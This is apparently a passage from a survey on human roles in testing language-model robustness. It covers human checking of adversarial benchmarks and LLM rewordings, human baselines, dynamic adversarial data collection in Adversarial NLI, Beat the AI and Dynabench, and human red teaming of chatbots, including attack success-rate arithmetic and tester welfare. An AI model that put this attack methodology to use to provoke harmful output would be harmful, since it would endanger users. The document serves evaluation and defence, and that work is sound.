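Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) made human checking part of building the *Adversarial GLUE* benchmark. They applied 14 kinds of attack to five language tasks and hired crowdworkers who had passed a short training test. Five workers labelled each altered item from the automatic word and sentence attacks, and the researchers kept an item only if at least four of them chose its original label.

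According to their abstract, around 90% of the examples were invalid or ambiguous, but the detailed breakdown supports a lower figure. Automatic filters had already removed 60% to 80% of the examples, partly because these failed to fool other models, which has nothing to do with validity. Of the remaining examples, roughly 30% to 40% were discarded because the workers disagreed and 20% to 30% because the label had changed. People therefore rejected roughly half or more of the examples they saw.

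Even this filter let through some debatable items. One published example changes "influenced" to "infected" in a question about which strangers have influenced your life the most. The model is expected to label the changed question as equivalent to one about who has had "the greatest influence on your life". A charitable reader would treat "infected" as a slip and agree, but a literal reader would have good reason to disagree.

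The largest of these checks, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023), asked 378 adults to judge more than 3,000 short texts, including reviews altered by nine word-swapping programs. Participants gave the altered reviews the intended label 71.9% of the time. The researchers treat the other 28% as cases where the alteration changed people's understanding, but participants also mislabelled 11% of the untouched reviews, so the alterations account for about 17 points. The results varied greatly between programs. For the two worst, people gave the intended label to only 55% of the texts, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. For four of the nine, they gave it about as often as they did for the original reviews.

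The number of swapped words had no measurable effect on whether people gave the intended label, so capping the number of edits does not make a test valid.

Participants also suspected computer alteration in 60% of the altered texts, compared with 21% of the originals. How much this matters depends on the purpose of the test. A scam message has to look natural to its victim, so an awkward one poses little threat. A test of how a chatbot copes with ordinary users can fairly include awkward text as long as the meaning is clear, because people write plenty of it.

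Searching for failures makes the problem worse, because a program that looks for wrong answers will also find questions whose correct answer has changed. In *Double Perturbation* (2021), people's judgment of whether a text was positive or negative did not change after a synonym swap in 85% of original examples, but in only 71% of the versions that a search program had built to make a classifier fail.

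### Rewordings by language models

Language models write far more fluent alterations than word-swapping programs, so the older figures do not apply to them. For *Adaptive Distraction* (2025), five computer science students checked 800 questions that GPT-4o-mini had altered, 200 from each of four benchmarks. Depending on the benchmark, they judged that 87% to 94% of the questions kept their meaning and 91% to 99% kept their answer. These rates are much higher than those for word-swapping programs. However, on the worst of the four benchmarks, a test of everyday reasoning, 9% of the altered questions no longer had the original answer, which is enough to outnumber the real failures of a strong model.

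Some of the remaining errors are hard to notice. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) describes a multiple-choice question that asks which two terms people use to describe weather. A model reworded the option "wind direction and amount of erosion" as "how much erosion occurs and which way the wind blows". Anyone who compared only the two options would have approved the new one because it means the same as the old one, but it no longer consists of two terms, as the question requires.

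Researchers often have a second language model do most of the checking and ask people to review a sample. For *SECA* (2025), two people with science or engineering degrees reviewed such a model's verdicts. The model had passed every rewording they accepted, but one reviewer rejected 23% of the rewordings it passed and the other rejected 32%. *SECA* describes the overall agreement as reasonably strong. But in a robustness test, passing a bad rewording is more harmful than rejecting a good one, because any error the bad rewording causes counts against the model being tested.

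People are not a perfect standard either. In *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026), two people judged 150 examples. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.63 on whether a rewording kept the meaning and 0.79 on whether an answer contained a hallucination. The model judge agreed with each person on meaning about as well as the two people agreed with each other, so it was roughly as good as a second annotator, who would also have left many cases unsettled.

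Sample size matters as well. For *When Protection Overrides Consequences*, the researchers read 50 of the rewritten prompts and found no changes of meaning. That is reassuring, but a sample of 50 would still have had about a 5% chance of containing no faulty rewrites if 6% of all the rewrites had been faulty. The researchers had also designed the study, so they knew what each prompt was supposed to mean. Yu and colleagues had at least three graduate students judge each of 500 pairs of questions without seeing any model's answers. The students' verdicts broadly matched those of the study's automatic judges.

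Reading everything in a large test is impractical. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) used GPT-4o mini to write five rewordings of each of about 54,000 questions. At 30 seconds each, one person would need about 2,250 hours to check all 270,000 rewordings.

People could save time by reading only the rewordings that a model got wrong. If it failed on 5% of all the rewordings, this would take about 110 hours. It would remove the spurious failures but miss cases where a model gets credit for repeating an old answer that is no longer correct. People could estimate how common those cases are by reading a random sample of the apparent successes.

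Clear instructions also help. For *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026), native speakers checked reworded sentences against a list of faults, such as a flipped negation, a different number, a reversed comparison, or a swapped subject and object. When they found a fault, they wrote a corrected version, and the researchers discarded nothing. Discarding every sentence that a model rewords badly would leave a test with only sentences that are easy to reword.

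### The changes users actually make

A valid rewording can still be one that no user would write. Tocchetti and colleagues criticize researchers for putting far more effort into artificial attacks than into defining the natural perturbations that a system will encounter. They argue that a robustness test should ideally cover the changes relevant to a particular field and setting, but the benchmark designers in their survey had not looked for ways to make their lists of changes more comprehensive.

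They do not think anyone can write a complete list, since new kinds of change will always turn up. Instead, they propose detailed taxonomies for each field, documentation that people maintain together, and software libraries that generate the changes semi-automatically. They also want ways to discover new kinds of change while a system is in use, possibly with its users' help. They have not tested these suggestions.

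The *perturber* catalogue is a step towards the shared library. Its standard definitions make results comparable, but they don't ensure that the results are relevant to a particular setting. A hospital cannot tell from a general catalogue which of the 68 alterations its patients produce, or whether they produce others that the catalogue lacks.

Dialect shows why it matters who draws up the list. In African American English, "My mother be dizzy after her tablets" means that she is regularly dizzy after taking them. A program that "corrects" this to "My mother is dizzy after her tablets" may turn a recurring side effect into a single episode, and a medical chatbot might reasonably give different advice about the two. A judge who does not speak the dialect could easily approve the change as a grammar correction. The same judge might also approve artificial dialect in which a program has misplaced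 "be". Speakers of the dialect are much better placed to write and check such items.

Disability also affects which changes a model should withstand. Someone who dictates because they cannot use a keyboard will rarely swap two neighbouring letters, but the dictation software may write "four" for "for" or leave out punctuation. A model that handles a standard set of typos well might still fail on these errors.

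General-purpose tools for altering text can damage a profession's vocabulary. *Adversarial Attack Classification and Robustness Testing for Large Language Models for Code* (2025) describes a manual check of programming tasks altered by 34 methods. The 28 methods from ReCode, a toolkit for testing code models, generally kept the tasks readable and their meaning intact. The other six came from a general text-attack toolkit and sometimes garbled the task, especially when they replaced words with synonyms. For example, a general thesaurus might offer "rope" as a synonym for "string", but a programmer would see at once that this is wrong for a string of text.

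Reports from users could fill some of the gaps. A chatbot might have a button for "that's not what I meant". Researchers could look through the reports for patterns, ask people from the affected group to check them, and add the valid ones to the test. But the reports would be a biased sample, because people cannot report a wrong answer that they believe, and those the system serves worst may stop using it.

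### Human baselines

People can also answer the altered questions themselves. A human baseline is the score that people get on the same test items as the model. For a robustness test, it should cover both the original and the altered versions, with different people answering each, because anyone who has seen one version may remember it. The useful figure is then

$$\text{excess drop} = (M_{\text{original}} - M_{\text{altered}}) - (H_{\text{original}} - H_{\text{altered}}),$$

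where $M$ is the model's score and $H$ is people's. If a model falls from 90% to 70% and people fall from 92% to 87%, the excess drop is 15 points. If people fall to 74%, it is only 2 points, and the alterations have probably made the questions harder or less clear for everyone.

A model's failure is not always acceptable just because people also score poorly. People confuse the names of hydroxyzine, which treats itching and anxiety, and hydralazine, which lowers blood pressure. A hospital would still want software that never confuses them. Human performance helps to explain a failure, but the acceptable failure rate depends on the consequences of a mistake and on what other safeguards are in place.

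How researchers select the items can also distort the comparison. In *Adversarial GLUE*, a randomly chosen annotator matched the majority's label on 85% to 92% of the checked items, depending on the task, while the best model averaged 61% on the full benchmark. But Wang and colleagues kept only checked items on which at least four of five annotators agreed, so a randomly chosen annotator was bound to score at least 80% on average. They also kept only attacks that fooled several models. Since the items had to be easy for people and hard for models, the gap shows that such items exist but not that they are common.

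Human baselines are often weak. Wei, Paskov and colleagues reviewed 113 baselines from evaluations of foundation models in *Model Evaluations Need Rigorous and Transparent Human Baselines* (2025), and 115 in the later version, *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (2025). They conclude that existing methods are neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to reliably measure differences between people and models, although developers often use these baselines to claim "super-human" performance.

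*What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) examines SuperGLUE, a set of ten language tasks. The best systems had beaten the human score on six of them, but on most of the ten tasks, people had answered only a small part of the test that the systems took in full. The human score of 89.0% on a set of yes-or-no questions came from 100 questions, about 3% of the test. A score from so few questions has a margin of error of about 6 points, so the best system's 92.4% was not clearly better.

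They also found that researchers calculated human scores in different ways. Some averaged individual scores, while others took a majority vote. If five people each answer correctly 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, their average score is 80%, but their majority vote is right 94% of the time. Where researchers reported pay, it ranged from $3.60 to $23.75 an hour, and Declerck and colleagues suspect that low pay led to careless answers. Some answer keys were also wrong. One passage describes shower gel as a "perfectly acceptable substitute" for shampoo, but the answer marked correct is that it is bad to wash your hair with it. A careful reader would lose a point there that a model might gain by picking up quirks of the dataset.

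Better reporting would let readers judge such comparisons. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for evaluations of chemical and biological risks, calls on developers to state how many people took part, how they were recruited, what qualifications they had, how much time they got, and what resources they could use. It also calls on developers who have no human baseline to explain why. None of these details is specific to chemistry or biology, so a robustness study could report them too, along with whether people saw the original or the altered items.

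### When competent judges disagree

A question can be badly written even when people do much better on it than models. Sung (2025), in *Creating and Evaluating Human-grounded AI Tools for Challenging and Trustworthy Text*, developed a score for how much harder a benchmark is for models than for people, which accounts for people's skill and for ambiguity in the questions. One question asks for the colour of the sky in Ivan Aivazovsky's painting *The Ninth Wave*. People answered correctly 67% of the time and models only 8%, but the question gets a low score because the sky has several colours and the question doesn't specify which part.

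Judges often disagree about whether two wordings are equivalent. In Morris and colleagues' study, only about five of the ten judges, on average, chose the most popular of the five possible ratings. This figure overstates the conflict, since "agree" and "strongly agree" count as different choices, but an average rating can still hide a real split. Rewording the Moon question as "Who were the first people to reach the Moon?" would divide competent judges, because some would accept a flight around it and others would insist on a landing. The best reply would mention both crews and explain the difference, but a scoring program that accepts only one pair of names might well mark it wrong.

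Researchers can rewrite a disputed question, accept more than one answer, or drop it. Dropping every disputed question is simplest, but real requests are often ambiguous, and noticing this is part of what makes a model useful. If researchers keep the disputed questions, they can report the score with and without them. For example, a model might withstand 90% of all rewordings but 97% of the undisputed ones. Reporting only the 90% would hide how much of the shortfall is open to dispute.

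Judges can also agree that two wordings are equivalent while disagreeing about the right answer. For example, they might disagree about whether a lukewarm film review is positive or negative, but agree that two versions of it say the same thing. Either label is then defensible, but a model that labels one version positive and the other negative is inconsistent. Researchers can measure this inconsistency without an answer key by comparing the model's two answers.

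Who is competent to judge depends on the question. A patient may use "tightness" and "pain" in the chest interchangeably, while a doctor may think the difference important enough to ask about. Patients know whether people like them would use either word for the same feeling, so they should help decide whether the rewording belongs in the test. Doctors are better judges of whether the model's advice should stay the same.

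## What do people find when they try to make a model fail?

Unlike judges of test items, who check changes that somebody else made, adversaries write their own inputs, see how the model responds, and try again. When researchers repeat this over several rounds and use the results to test and train the next model, they call it dynamic adversarial data collection.

Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, developed an influential version for natural language inference (NLI). In this task, a model reads a passage and decides whether a further sentence is definitely correct given the passage, definitely incorrect, or neither. Each round had four steps:

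1. A paid online worker received a passage and one of the three labels. The worker wrote a sentence that fitted the label, hoping that the model would choose a different one.
2. The model answered at once, and the worker saw how probable it considered each label. If it chose the right one, the worker tried again, with a limit of five tries in the first round and ten in later rounds.
3. If the model chose a wrong label, the worker suggested why, and two other people checked the sentence. A third person settled disagreements between them, and the researchers discarded sentences that remained in dispute.
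4. The researchers set aside some of the verified errors as a test set, trained a stronger model with the rest of the data, and began the next round with new passages.

According to one passage, people use melee weapons in hand-to-hand fighting, unlike weapons that act at a distance. A worker wrote, "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat." The model labelled this correct, but two of the three checkers agreed with the worker that it was incorrect, so the model's label counted as a verified error.

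Workers tend to have habits of phrasing that a model can learn. Nie and colleagues therefore put some workers' sentences only in the test sets, so that a model could not do well on those sentences just by recognising a familiar style.

### Error rates in Adversarial NLI

Workers attacked BERT in the first round and several copies of RoBERTa, a stronger model from Facebook, in the other two. The system picked one of these copies at random for each try. The third round added passages from news, fiction, debates and how-to guides, so its Wikipedia passages give the fairest comparison with earlier rounds.

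| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 3, Wikipedia only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors before checking | 29.7% | 16.6% | 17.5% | 14.8% |
| Verified errors | 18.3% | 8.1% | 8.6% | 6.9% |
| Average number of tries | 3.4 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 7.4 |
| Mean time per verified example | 199 s | 355 s | 284 s | 337 s |
| Median time per verified example | 125 s | 189 s | 157 s | 190 s |

The models became harder to fool, but people without special training could still do it, typically in about three minutes. Checking the apparent errors also mattered more as the models improved. Checkers confirmed about 62% of them in the first round, but only 49% in the second. Without the checkers, the researchers would have counted about twice as many errors in the later rounds.

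Nie and colleagues also treat the rising number of tries and the longer times as signs of better models. This evidence is weaker because they doubled the limit on tries after the first round, which by itself tends to raise the average, and increased pay as the task became harder. The mean time on Wikipedia passages also fell slightly between the second and third rounds.

### Beat the AI

*Beat the AI* (Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues, 2020) used a similar method for reading comprehension. A worker wrote a question about a passage and highlighted the answer, and the model then answered the same question. A program compared the words in the two answers and counted the model's answer as correct if they overlapped enough, so "New York City" could match "New York".

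The researchers ran this separately against three models and collected 12,000 questions for each. BiDAF, the oldest, was much weaker than BERT and RoBERTa.

| Model attacked | Questions that beat the model | Mean time per task | Questions that other people could answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 59.4% | 552 s | 88.0% |
| BERT | 47.1% | 722 s | 85.4% |
| RoBERTa | 44.0% | 686 s | 82.6% |

The times are for a task of up to five successful questions. Some of those questions later failed the human check, so the times do not show how long each valid question took. Workers earned $2 per task, and the whole project cost about $27,000, or 75 cents per question.

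The last column leniently counts a question as answerable if at least one of three other people gave a matching answer. Even so, the share of answerable questions fell as the models got stronger. Workers had beaten the stronger models partly with questions that people also found hard, so a model's low score on these questions should be compared with a human baseline.

### What became of Dynabench

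Facebook AI (2021) says it launched Dynabench in September 2020 to make this kind of testing continuous. *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) describes an open platform where anyone from a linguist to a paid crowdworker can try to make current models fail through a web browser. It began with four tasks, and people verified model errors in 33.2% of the examples for natural language inference, 33.7% for question answering, 35.0% for judging whether a text is positive or negative, and 43.9% for detecting hate speech.

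The NLI figure is hard to reconcile with the 9.5% that Nie and colleagues report across their three rounds, because the two figures cover nearly all the same examples. Most likely, one calculation counts every attempt and the other counts only the examples that researchers kept. Kiela and colleagues themselves mention that the error rate in the later rounds was below 10%. An error rate for human attacks therefore means little unless researchers also say what they divided by.

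The platform grew quickly. *Dynatask* (Thrush, Tirumala and colleagues, 2022) introduced a tool that let researchers set up a new task with a short configuration file instead of months of programming. By then, 5,595 crowdworkers had taken part and the platform had collected about 559,000 examples for 24 tasks.

Facebook later handed Dynabench to MLCommons, an industry consortium known for its hardware benchmarks. MLCommons first gave Dynabench its own working group, then merged it with DataPerf, a project on dataset quality. When it announced the merger, MLCommons still presented attacks by humans on models as central to Dynabench.

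Dynabench was meant to replace fixed benchmarks, but some competitions later used it mainly to host them, without any attacks. A machine translation competition covering more than 10,000 language pairs used it for leaderboards and for running models. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) describes a competition on training language models with little text that used it the same way.

### Training on the failures

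Researchers also hope that training on people's successful attacks will make models more robust. A study by Kaushik and colleagues compared training on one round of adversarial questions with training on ordinary ones, and found that the adversarial questions helped only on tests that people had also written to fool a model. The models may have learnt only to handle one style of attack.

Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, tested whether more rounds would help. They ran three versions of an NLI task side by side for 20 rounds. Workers in one version wrote sentences without seeing a model, those in another attacked a model that never changed, and those in the third attacked a model that the researchers retrained after every round. The researchers collected 550 sentences per round for each version, at the same time of day,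 and let nobody work on more than one version.

The researchers then trained a model on each collection and tested all three on about 980 new sentences, which they and five other specialists had written without trying to fool any particular model. After four rounds, the model trained on ordinary sentences was the most accurate. After twenty, the best model was the one trained on sentences from attacks on the updated model, and it made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary sentences. It did so even though its collection was the smallest after checking, with 6,911 usable sentences compared with 7,684 ordinary ones.

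This is good evidence that attacks can improve performance on inputs that weren't designed as attacks. However, all the sentences concerned the same ten passages, while a chatbot faces a far wider range of requests. Using only ten passages let the model improve quickly, which made 20 rounds feasible. Each version had the same number of sentences, but the costs may have differed because workers earned a bonus for fooling a model.

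### How much progress can the rounds guarantee?

*A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* (Shirali, Abebe and Hardt, 2022) studies the question mathematically, under generous assumptions. It assumes that a perfect model exists, that in every round developers find a model with an error of at most $\varepsilon$ on the current data, and that people then find all of that model's mistakes, in their true proportions. The next round's data are an equal mixture of the starting data and the mistakes from each earlier round. At the end, the models from all the rounds vote on each input.

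If developers could fit the data perfectly, three rounds would be enough for a majority vote of the three models to be correct on every input. No model would repeat an earlier model's mistake, so at most one of the three could be wrong about any input.

In practice some error remains. Suppose that the starting data match real use and that $\varepsilon$ is 1%. The first model is then wrong about at most 1% of inputs. Its mistakes make up half of the second round's data, so the second model can get at most 2% of them wrong without exceeding its own 1% limit. Both models are therefore wrong about at most

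$$\varepsilon \times 2\varepsilon = 2\varepsilon^2 = 0.02\%$$

of inputs. The same reasoning gives limits of $3\varepsilon^2$ for the first and third models and $6\varepsilon^2$ for the second and third. The vote goes wrong only if at least two models do, so its error is at most $11\varepsilon^2$, or 0.11%. That is about a ninth of the original error. With an $\varepsilon$ above about 9%, this simple calculation guarantees no improvement at all, because $11\varepsilon^2$ is then larger than $\varepsilon$.

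Shirali and colleagues prove that more rounds do not improve the guarantee beyond the order of $\varepsilon^2$, because in some cases the error never drops below $\varepsilon^2/8$. The error persists because a model can repeat mistakes from earlier rounds. After 19 rounds, the mistakes from any one round make up only a twentieth of the data, so a model with an overall error of 1% could get 20% of them wrong again.

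Progress can also stall when people disagree about the right answers. If part of the data has essentially random labels, no model can predict them, so people keep reporting those items as errors. When such items occur at a higher rate than the error rate developers can achieve, they come to make up a substantial part of the data. Discarding disputed items reduces this problem.

Shirali and colleagues found a design with a better guarantee. In this design, the combined vote from three rounds counts as a single model, which people then attack. The process repeats until there are three combined models to vote, and the error then falls to the order of $\varepsilon^3$. But this requires building nine models one after another, and the researchers admit that it would be much harder to organise.

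They also simulated the simpler design with existing images and NLI examples, giving more weight to the examples each model got wrong. The error levelled off above zero in both cases, although a perfect answer was possible. No people took part, so the simulations show that the mathematical problem can occur with ordinary data, but not how often human attackers would encounter it.

The theory is compatible with the benefits that Wallace and colleagues saw long after the third round. Under the theory, nobody can guarantee further progress, but some sequences of rounds may still do well. Wallace and colleagues also used one model trained on all the data instead of a vote. They stopped at 20 rounds because accuracy had begun to level off, so their results do not show that progress would have continued.

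### Are the items fair to other models?

An input that fools one model may be easy for another. BERT scored 0% on the first Adversarial NLI test because the test was made of examples BERT had got wrong. RoBERTa, trained on the same non-adversarial data, scored 47.6%. RoBERTa was the better model, but the size of the gap depends on which model people had attacked.

Bartolo and colleagues retrained each of their three models on the same data with different random settings. On questions that the original copy had always got wrong, the new copies gave exactly the right answer between 11% and 20% of the time. Some of the weaknesses that people had found therefore came from chance in one training run rather than from the model's design.

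Attacking several models reduces this problem. The later rounds of Adversarial NLI used multiple copies of RoBERTa, and nobody attacked XLNet, a model with a different design. After both had trained on the same data, XLNet scored 50.7% and 48.3% on the tests from the second and third rounds, only a little above RoBERTa's 48.9% and 44.4%. For the fourth round, Kiela and colleagues used models of two designs. They assume that a varied group of models can reasonably stand in for future ones if its members are good enough at the task, but they admit they cannot guarantee this.

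Questions written to fool an older model can still help train a stronger one. After training on ordinary questions, RoBERTa scored 22.1 out of 100 for word overlap on questions written to fool it. Training on questions written to fool BiDAF, a weaker model, raised this to 39.9, almost as high as the 41.0 it reached after training on questions written to fool RoBERTa itself. The BiDAF questions soon became less useful as a test, though, because RoBERTa could score 73.2 on them, compared with 78.5 for people.

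### Rare failures

People who look for failures find them in different proportions than users do. Tedeschi and colleagues warn in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* that a large number of adversarial examples can overemphasise rare events, and that annotators may concentrate on a few peculiarities of the model. For example, a chatbot might fail on one request in a hundred because of misspelt drug names, and on one in a million because of a strange riddle. If testers enjoy writing riddles, the test could contain more riddles than misspellings.

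Training a model only on adversarial questions can make it worse at ordinary ones. RoBERTa scored 82.8 on ordinary reading questions after training on ordinary questions, but 72.1 after training on the same number of questions written to make it fail. When Bartolo and colleagues added the adversarial questions to the full set of ordinary ones, the score no longer dropped.

Kiela and colleagues likewise recommend testing models on both kinds of data. They consider the worst case more interesting than the average case, because systems in critical settings have to cope with it. That is persuasive when a failure could injure somebody, but if it would only annoy people, how often it happens matters more, and an adversarial test cannot measure that.

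They also found that workers wrote more varied attacks when they edited a real product or service review than when they invented a sentence. To detect forgetting, where a model gets worse on attacks from earlier rounds, they suggest testing on every earlier round as well as the latest one, perhaps with less weight on the older rounds.

Collecting examples that make a model fail costs more than ordinary data collection. Kiela and colleagues say that creating and checking an Adversarial NLI example costs about $1, compared with 50 to 64 cents per example for two conventional NLI datasets. They hope a harder test will stay useful for longer. The cost per example is also likely to rise as models improve, because people need more attempts to find each failure.

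### Red teaming

Dynabench focused on tasks where it is fairly clear whether a model is wrong. For models that write free text, Kiela and colleagues suggested asking the annotator whether the output is good enough. Human red teaming of a chatbot works similarly. Testers talk with the chatbot, and they or other reviewers decide whether any reply breaks a rule, for example by insulting a group of people or revealing private information.

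Organisers can recruit crowdworkers, members of the public, their own staff or outside specialists, and the choice affects what they find. Crowdworkers are relatively easy to recruit in large numbers and can recognise an insult, but they may miss a dangerous error in a medical answer. In the early Anthropic study of RLHF by Bai and colleagues, crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful replies and marked the more harmful of two. Such comparisons are useful for training, but they do not measure how often a model behaves badly, because a reply can be marked as the more harmful of two even when both are harmless.

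Hate speech detection on Dynabench comes close to red teaming with trained staff. Kiela and colleagues describe four rounds in which analysts wrote material to trick a classifier. In the last three rounds, the analysts also wrote a slightly altered version of about half of the entries, with the opposite label. The final classifier scored 94% on a separate set of diagnostic tests that had not come from these attacks. The separate tests are important because a fall in the analysts' success rate could mean that they had run out of ideas, not that the classifier had improved.

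Developers' safety reports commonly include red teaming by staff and outside specialists, and NIST's ARIA pilot used it alongside field tests. Success rates from such exercises depend heavily on what the organisers count. Suppose each attempt has a 2% chance of success, independently of the others. The chance that a tester succeeds at least once in $k$ attempts is

$$1 - (1 - 0.02)^k,$$

which is 18% for 10 attempts and 87% for 100. The same model could therefore have a success rate of 2% per attempt and 87% per tester. Real testers learn from their failures, so the second figure could be even higher.

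Pay can also distort the count. If testers earn a bonus for every success, they have a reason to repeat one trick with small variations, and 500 successes may reveal only one weakness. Organisers can reduce this distortion by also reporting how many distinct weaknesses testers found and how severe they are.

A fixed budget makes comparisons fairer. Organisers can give every model the same number of testers, with similar skills, hours and pay, and assign the testers at random. Wallace and colleagues similarly collected the same number of sentences for each method. But the result applies only to that budget, and a determined attacker may spend much longer on a model than any tester did.

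Finding no failure is weak evidence of safety. If $n$ independent attempts to make a model fail are all unsuccessful, the highest success rate plausible at the usual 95% level is about $3/n$. After 300 unsuccessful attempts, the true rate could be as high as 1%, or 10,000 successes in a million attempts. This limit holds only for attempts like those already made. Human testers who adapt to a defence can often defeat it even after it has passed a fixed set of tests. Programs can make many more attempts, but the extra attempts do not help if they all miss the same weakness.

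### The effects on testers

Some testers spend their working day writing and reading abuse, which helps explain the harm to their wellbeing that the Ada Lovelace Institute noted. Checking their work makes the evidence trustworthy, but it also spreads the harm to reviewers, who read the same material. If two people check each item, 10,000 abusive texts mean 20,000 further readings.

For the hate speech task, Kiela and colleagues hired analysts instead of paying anonymous crowdworkers for each text. They say they did this because online hate is complex, and they gave each analyst training, support and feedback throughout the work. This makes it easier to notice when an analyst is struggling, but it also concentrates the exposure to hate speech on a few people. They also mention the risk that a model will adapt too closely to a small group of writers.

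Members of the groups that abuse targets are often good at recognising coded insults, but they may also be the most affected by reading them. Organisers can tell people beforehand what they will see, let them refuse particular topics without losing pay, and limit the hours they spend on the worst material. Paying a bonus for each harmful reply works against these precautions, because it gives people a financial reason to continue when they would rather stop.

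## What can developers and domain experts diagnose?

A successful attack shows that a model fails on some input, but without knowing the cause, nobody can tell which other inputs will also make it fail. Developers and domain experts can look for the cause. Tocchetti and colleagues call this robustness by human-knowledge diagnosis and make it their main proposal for involving people in robustness research.

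The usual way to prepare a model for unfamiliar data is to collect or generate some, then test and train the model on it. Developers often can't do this. Contracts and privacy rules may stop them from seeing the data their model receives in use, and the model's purpose may change after they have built it. In diagnosis, people try to predict failures without such data. They state which features of an input the model should rely on, then use tools to find which features it does rely on. If the two differ, the model may fail on unfamiliar data.

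### Cows on grass

Imagine a classifier that labels photographs as cows or camels. In 95% of the developers' photographs, the cows stand on grass and the camels on sand. A classifier that looks only at the ground will score 95% on test photographs of the same kind, so the score gives no hint of a problem. Diagnosis could find it in three steps:

1. People list the features that distinguish the animals, such as the hump, the shape of the head and the length of the legs. Tocchetti and colleagues suggest collecting such knowledge through crowdsourcing or online games.
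2. Developers cover one small patch of a photograph at a time and record how far the classifier's score for the correct animal falls. A large fall means that the patch was important.
3. They compare the important patches with the list. If the patches that show the animal account for only a fifth of the total fall in score, the classifier is mostly using the background.

The developers can now predict that the classifier will call a cow on a beach a camel, even if they have no such photograph. If the ground matches the animal in only 60% of users' photographs, accuracy will drop from 95% to 60%. They can check the diagnosis by pasting a cow onto a picture of sand and seeing whether the label changes.

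The second step is less reliable than it looks. Tocchetti and colleagues point out that a map of important patches shows which parts of an image the model relies on, but not which feature it uses there. If the cow's back is important, the classifier may be using its outline, colour or coat texture. They therefore want more research on explanations that use concepts people recognise, with people helping to name those concepts.

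Researchers have tried parts of this approach. According to the survey, Liu and colleagues had people describe patterns in a small set of unanticipated mistakes, then trained classifiers to recognise them in new inputs. Stacey and colleagues used people's explanations of the right answers to train a language model to rely on similar features.

### Do human-like features make a model robust?

A model's robustness depends on whether the features it uses still indicate the right answer in new conditions. Diagnosis assumes that a model will be more robust if it relies on the same features as people. This is plausible for the cow, whose shape stays the same on a beach, but people's use of a feature does not guarantee that it will remain reliable. A classifier might recognise cows by a fine texture that people hardly notice and work well against any background. Another might recognise camels by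 the hump, as people do, and fail when luggage covers it.

The evidence that Tocchetti and colleagues summarise is mixed. Kortylewski and colleagues built image classifiers that recognise objects by their parts, and these worked better when part of the object was hidden. Li and colleagues made models more robust by combining adversarial training with constraints that kept their features meaningful to people. Both groups changed more than how human-like the features were, so the other changes may explain some of the improvement. Chen and colleagues tested text models that first select the relevant words and then base their decision on them. These models resisted some attacks better than ordinary ones but remained fragile in other situations.

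Nourelahi and colleagues found less support for the assumption. They examined methods for handling unfamiliar data and checked whether the resulting models relied on the features people would expect. No model did consistently better on both. Explanations can also be wrong, since Woods and colleagues found that adversarial attacks make them less faithful to what the model is doing.

A mismatch is therefore a good reason to run a further test, but a match is only weak evidence of robustness.

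### Features of generative models

It is much harder to show which features a generative model relies on. A classifier produces one label, whereas a chatbot writes a 300-word answer through several hundred choices, each of which may depend on different parts of the prompt and on the words it has already written. The chatbot can produce an explanation on request, but the explanation is generated text too and may not describe how it arrived at the answer. It is also hard to list the features a model should rely on to write a good poem or give good advice.

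The idea applies best when an expert can name a factor that should or should not affect the model's answer. For example, advice on a drug dose may need to change with the patient's weight, but should not change with their surname. The expert can change one of these and see whether the advice changes, without looking inside the model.

Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, gave a reading comprehension model statements such as "John is not a doctor, Mary is" and asked who was a doctor. The model wrongly chose the man 89.1% of the time. When the man was the doctor, it wrongly chose the woman only 3.2% of the time. For secretaries the pattern was reversed, with 4.0% wrong answers when the woman was the secretary and 60.5% when the man was. The model was clearly using gender to answer a question that the text had already answered.

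### CheckList

Ribeiro and colleagues developed CheckList, a method that helps people turn such knowledge into tests. Users draw up a table with a row for each capability that the task requires, such as understanding negation, names or the order of events. They then try to fill in three columns:

- A minimum functionality test uses simple examples with known answers. For instance, a sentiment classifier should not label "The food is not poor" as negative.
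- An invariance test makes a change that should not affect the output, such as replacing one city with another in a message to an airline.
- A directional expectation test makes a change with a predictable effect. Adding "You are lame" to a message should not make its sentiment more positive.

Templates turn one idea into many examples. A single template with three negations, four verbs and five nouns gives 60 sentences. A language model can suggest words for the blanks, and the user picks the suitable ones.

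These tests revealed problems that did not show up in ordinary accuracy scores. BERT, trained to classify film reviews, was right on 91.5% of the test reviews that contained a negation, but it failed on 84.8% of simple sentences such as "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't". The change of subject from films to flights may explain a little of this gap, but hardly most of it.

Ribeiro and colleagues also spent about five hours with the Microsoft team responsible for a commercial sentiment classifier. The team thought of roughly 30 tests, and the two groups together implemented about 20 of them. They found many previously unknown bugs in a product that had already gone through repeated rounds of testing and repair. However, the researchers helped to write the tests, and no comparison group spent five hours testing in another way.

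A controlled study with 18 participants provides better evidence. All had some training in language processing, and each had two hours, including time for instructions, to test a model that detects duplicate questions. Ribeiro and colleagues split them into three equal groups. The first received no guidance, the second a list of capabilities, and the third both the list and the templates. The table shows averages per person.

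| | No guidance | List | List and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests created | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Examples per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198.0 |
| Capabilities tested | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Bugs worth fixing | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

The list alone accounts for 3.3 of the 4.0 extra bugs. With only six people in each group, the further gain from templates could easily be due to chance. Participants judged for themselves which bugs were worth fixing, but someone who had written none of the tests gave nearly identical ratings overall.

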